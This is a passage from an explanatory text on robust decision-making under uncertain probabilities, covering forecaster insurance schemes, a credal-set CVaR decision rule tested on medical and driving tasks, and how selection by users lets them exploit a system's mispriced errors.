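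The forecaster bears the cost of its errors. If the product works only 10% of the time, Alice's bet costs the forecaster $4.80 on average. A user who knows that the product doesn't work could place the bet without wanting the product. If the robust model's owner offered this insurance at 0.3, the ticket buyer could pay 29 for the ticket, sell the same risk to the forecaster for 30, and keep 1 for certain.

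Zhao and Ermon therefore have the forecaster adjust its probabilities and ranges after each bet. They prove that its average loss per bet goes to zero whatever the users do, if stakes are bounded and the forecaster keeps adjusting. The guaranteed rate is slow, since cutting the bound on average loss tenfold takes more than 10,000 times as many bets. The total loss may also keep growing while the average shrinks.

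They tested the scheme on a large airline's flight records from 2015, with simulated passengers. Insurance against delays made cautious passengers more willing to fly. This increased both the airline's revenue and the total benefit to the airline and its passengers.

### Unknown probabilities and known risks

All these remedies deal with probabilities that may be wrong. But a user may also want protection from a severe risk whose probability is known. Löhr and colleagues propose a rule with a separate setting for each problem. Given an input $x$ with credal set $Q_x$, it chooses the action $a$ that minimises

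$$\max_{q \in Q_x} \; \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[(c(Y, a) - v)_+\bigr],$$

where $c(Y, a)$ is the cost of the action if the outcome is $Y$, and $v$ is the same kind of threshold as in CVaR training, set by the fraction $\tau$. A second parameter, $\alpha$, controls the size of the credal set, which is also larger when the training data contain few examples similar to $x$. If $\tau$ is 1, the rule is ordinary MEU. If $\alpha$ is 1, the set contains a single distribution and the rule just minimises CVaR. For a classifier, the action is the distribution it outputs, and $c$ is its loss.

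One setting allows for thin data and the other for bad luck, so using both isn't double counting. It would be double counting if someone had already inflated the costs to allow for wrong probabilities.

In a test on tissue images, the rule's average loss in the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of cases was no higher than that of competing methods at every level of image corruption. Its overall average loss was slightly higher on clean or lightly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones. Making the credal sets as large as possible pushed the outputs towards equal probabilities for every class, which kept the worst losses low but made the average loss much higher.

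In a simulated hospital, sending a patient with sepsis home carries a loss of 20, while intensive care carries a loss of 8 for a healthy patient and 2 for one with sepsis. The training data contained only about six patients from an unusual group of sepsis cases. The new method cut CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the average loss by 21%, from 1.63 to 1.97, compared with minimising expected loss under a single distribution.

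Much of this success came from the credal sets. When the researchers applied the same rule to a single distribution or to sets from an ensemble, CVaR also fell, but the average cost roughly tripled because nearly every patient was sent to intensive care. With 30 unusual sepsis cases in the training data, the ensemble's sets worked about as well as the new ones (6.36 against 6.49).

In a driving task, an agent could take a short route with a 27% chance of crashing and an expected reward of 20.4, or a safe detour with a reward of 14. The agent that used the new rule took the detour and never crashed, but its expected reward was nearly a third lower than on the short route. An agent that minimised CVaR with a single estimated crash probability took the short route as long as its data contained no crashes. Ambiguity explains only part of the new agent's caution, though. If the true crash probability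 were known, an expected utility maximiser would take the short route, but an agent using the new rule would still take the detour because the rule focuses on the worst cases. On a larger map, taking the detour reduced the expected reward by only 3%. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their credal sets can come with formal guarantees like those of conformal prediction.

### When an error becomes exploitation

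Someone can exploit a system's errors if they can choose which cases it faces or which side of a trade it takes. Suppose half the machines fail 10% of the time and half fail 30% of the time, a failure costs 100, and the maintenance department pays 35 to repair every machine it reviews. It wastes 15 per machine on average, which is ordinary inefficiency if nobody influences which machines it reviews. But if the repair company submits only the more reliable machines, the waste rises to 25 per machine.

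Grünwald works out the condition for an example of dilation, the effect behind the money pump with the coin. For the coin, his suggestion means ignoring the answer about whether H and U have the same truth value, though he admits this looks silly to a strict Bayesian. An agent that still values the ticket on H at 0.5 refuses the stranger's 0.25 after either answer, so it has no reason to pay a fee beforehand. On average, it does exactly as well as it expects, provided the offers don't depend on the answer.

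If they do, the protection disappears. Suppose the stranger knows that U has a probability of 0.8 and sells tickets on H for 0.45 only after the answer "different", when H has a probability of 0.2. The agent expects to gain 0.05 per ticket but loses 0.25 on average.

Ignoring the answer also protects the agent only on bets on H. After the answer "same", tickets on H and U pay the same amount, but the agent still values them at 0.5 and 0.2. If the agent owns a ticket on U, the stranger can buy it for 0.25 and sell the agent a ticket on H for 0.45. This leaves the agent 0.20 worse off in every remaining state.

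Selection also undermines calibration and prediction sets, because their guarantees hold on average over all cases. Lists that are right for 90% of machines don't protect a firm from someone who brings only machines from the other 10%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because owners of unreliable machines are more likely to want insurance, and software that compares offers will tend to send each case to the firm that has mispriced it.

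How the forecaster should set prices also depends on whether users can choose their side of the bet. Zhao and Ermon show that if users only insure against the same outcome, such as a delayed flight, the forecaster can bring its average loss to zero by adjusting a single price. Their method for users who may take either side also needs a gap between the buying and selling prices.

A city that salts its roads too often because of a robust frost forecast faces no such opponent, since nobody chooses the weather. It pays for the extra salt, and it can estimate that cost from past winters.
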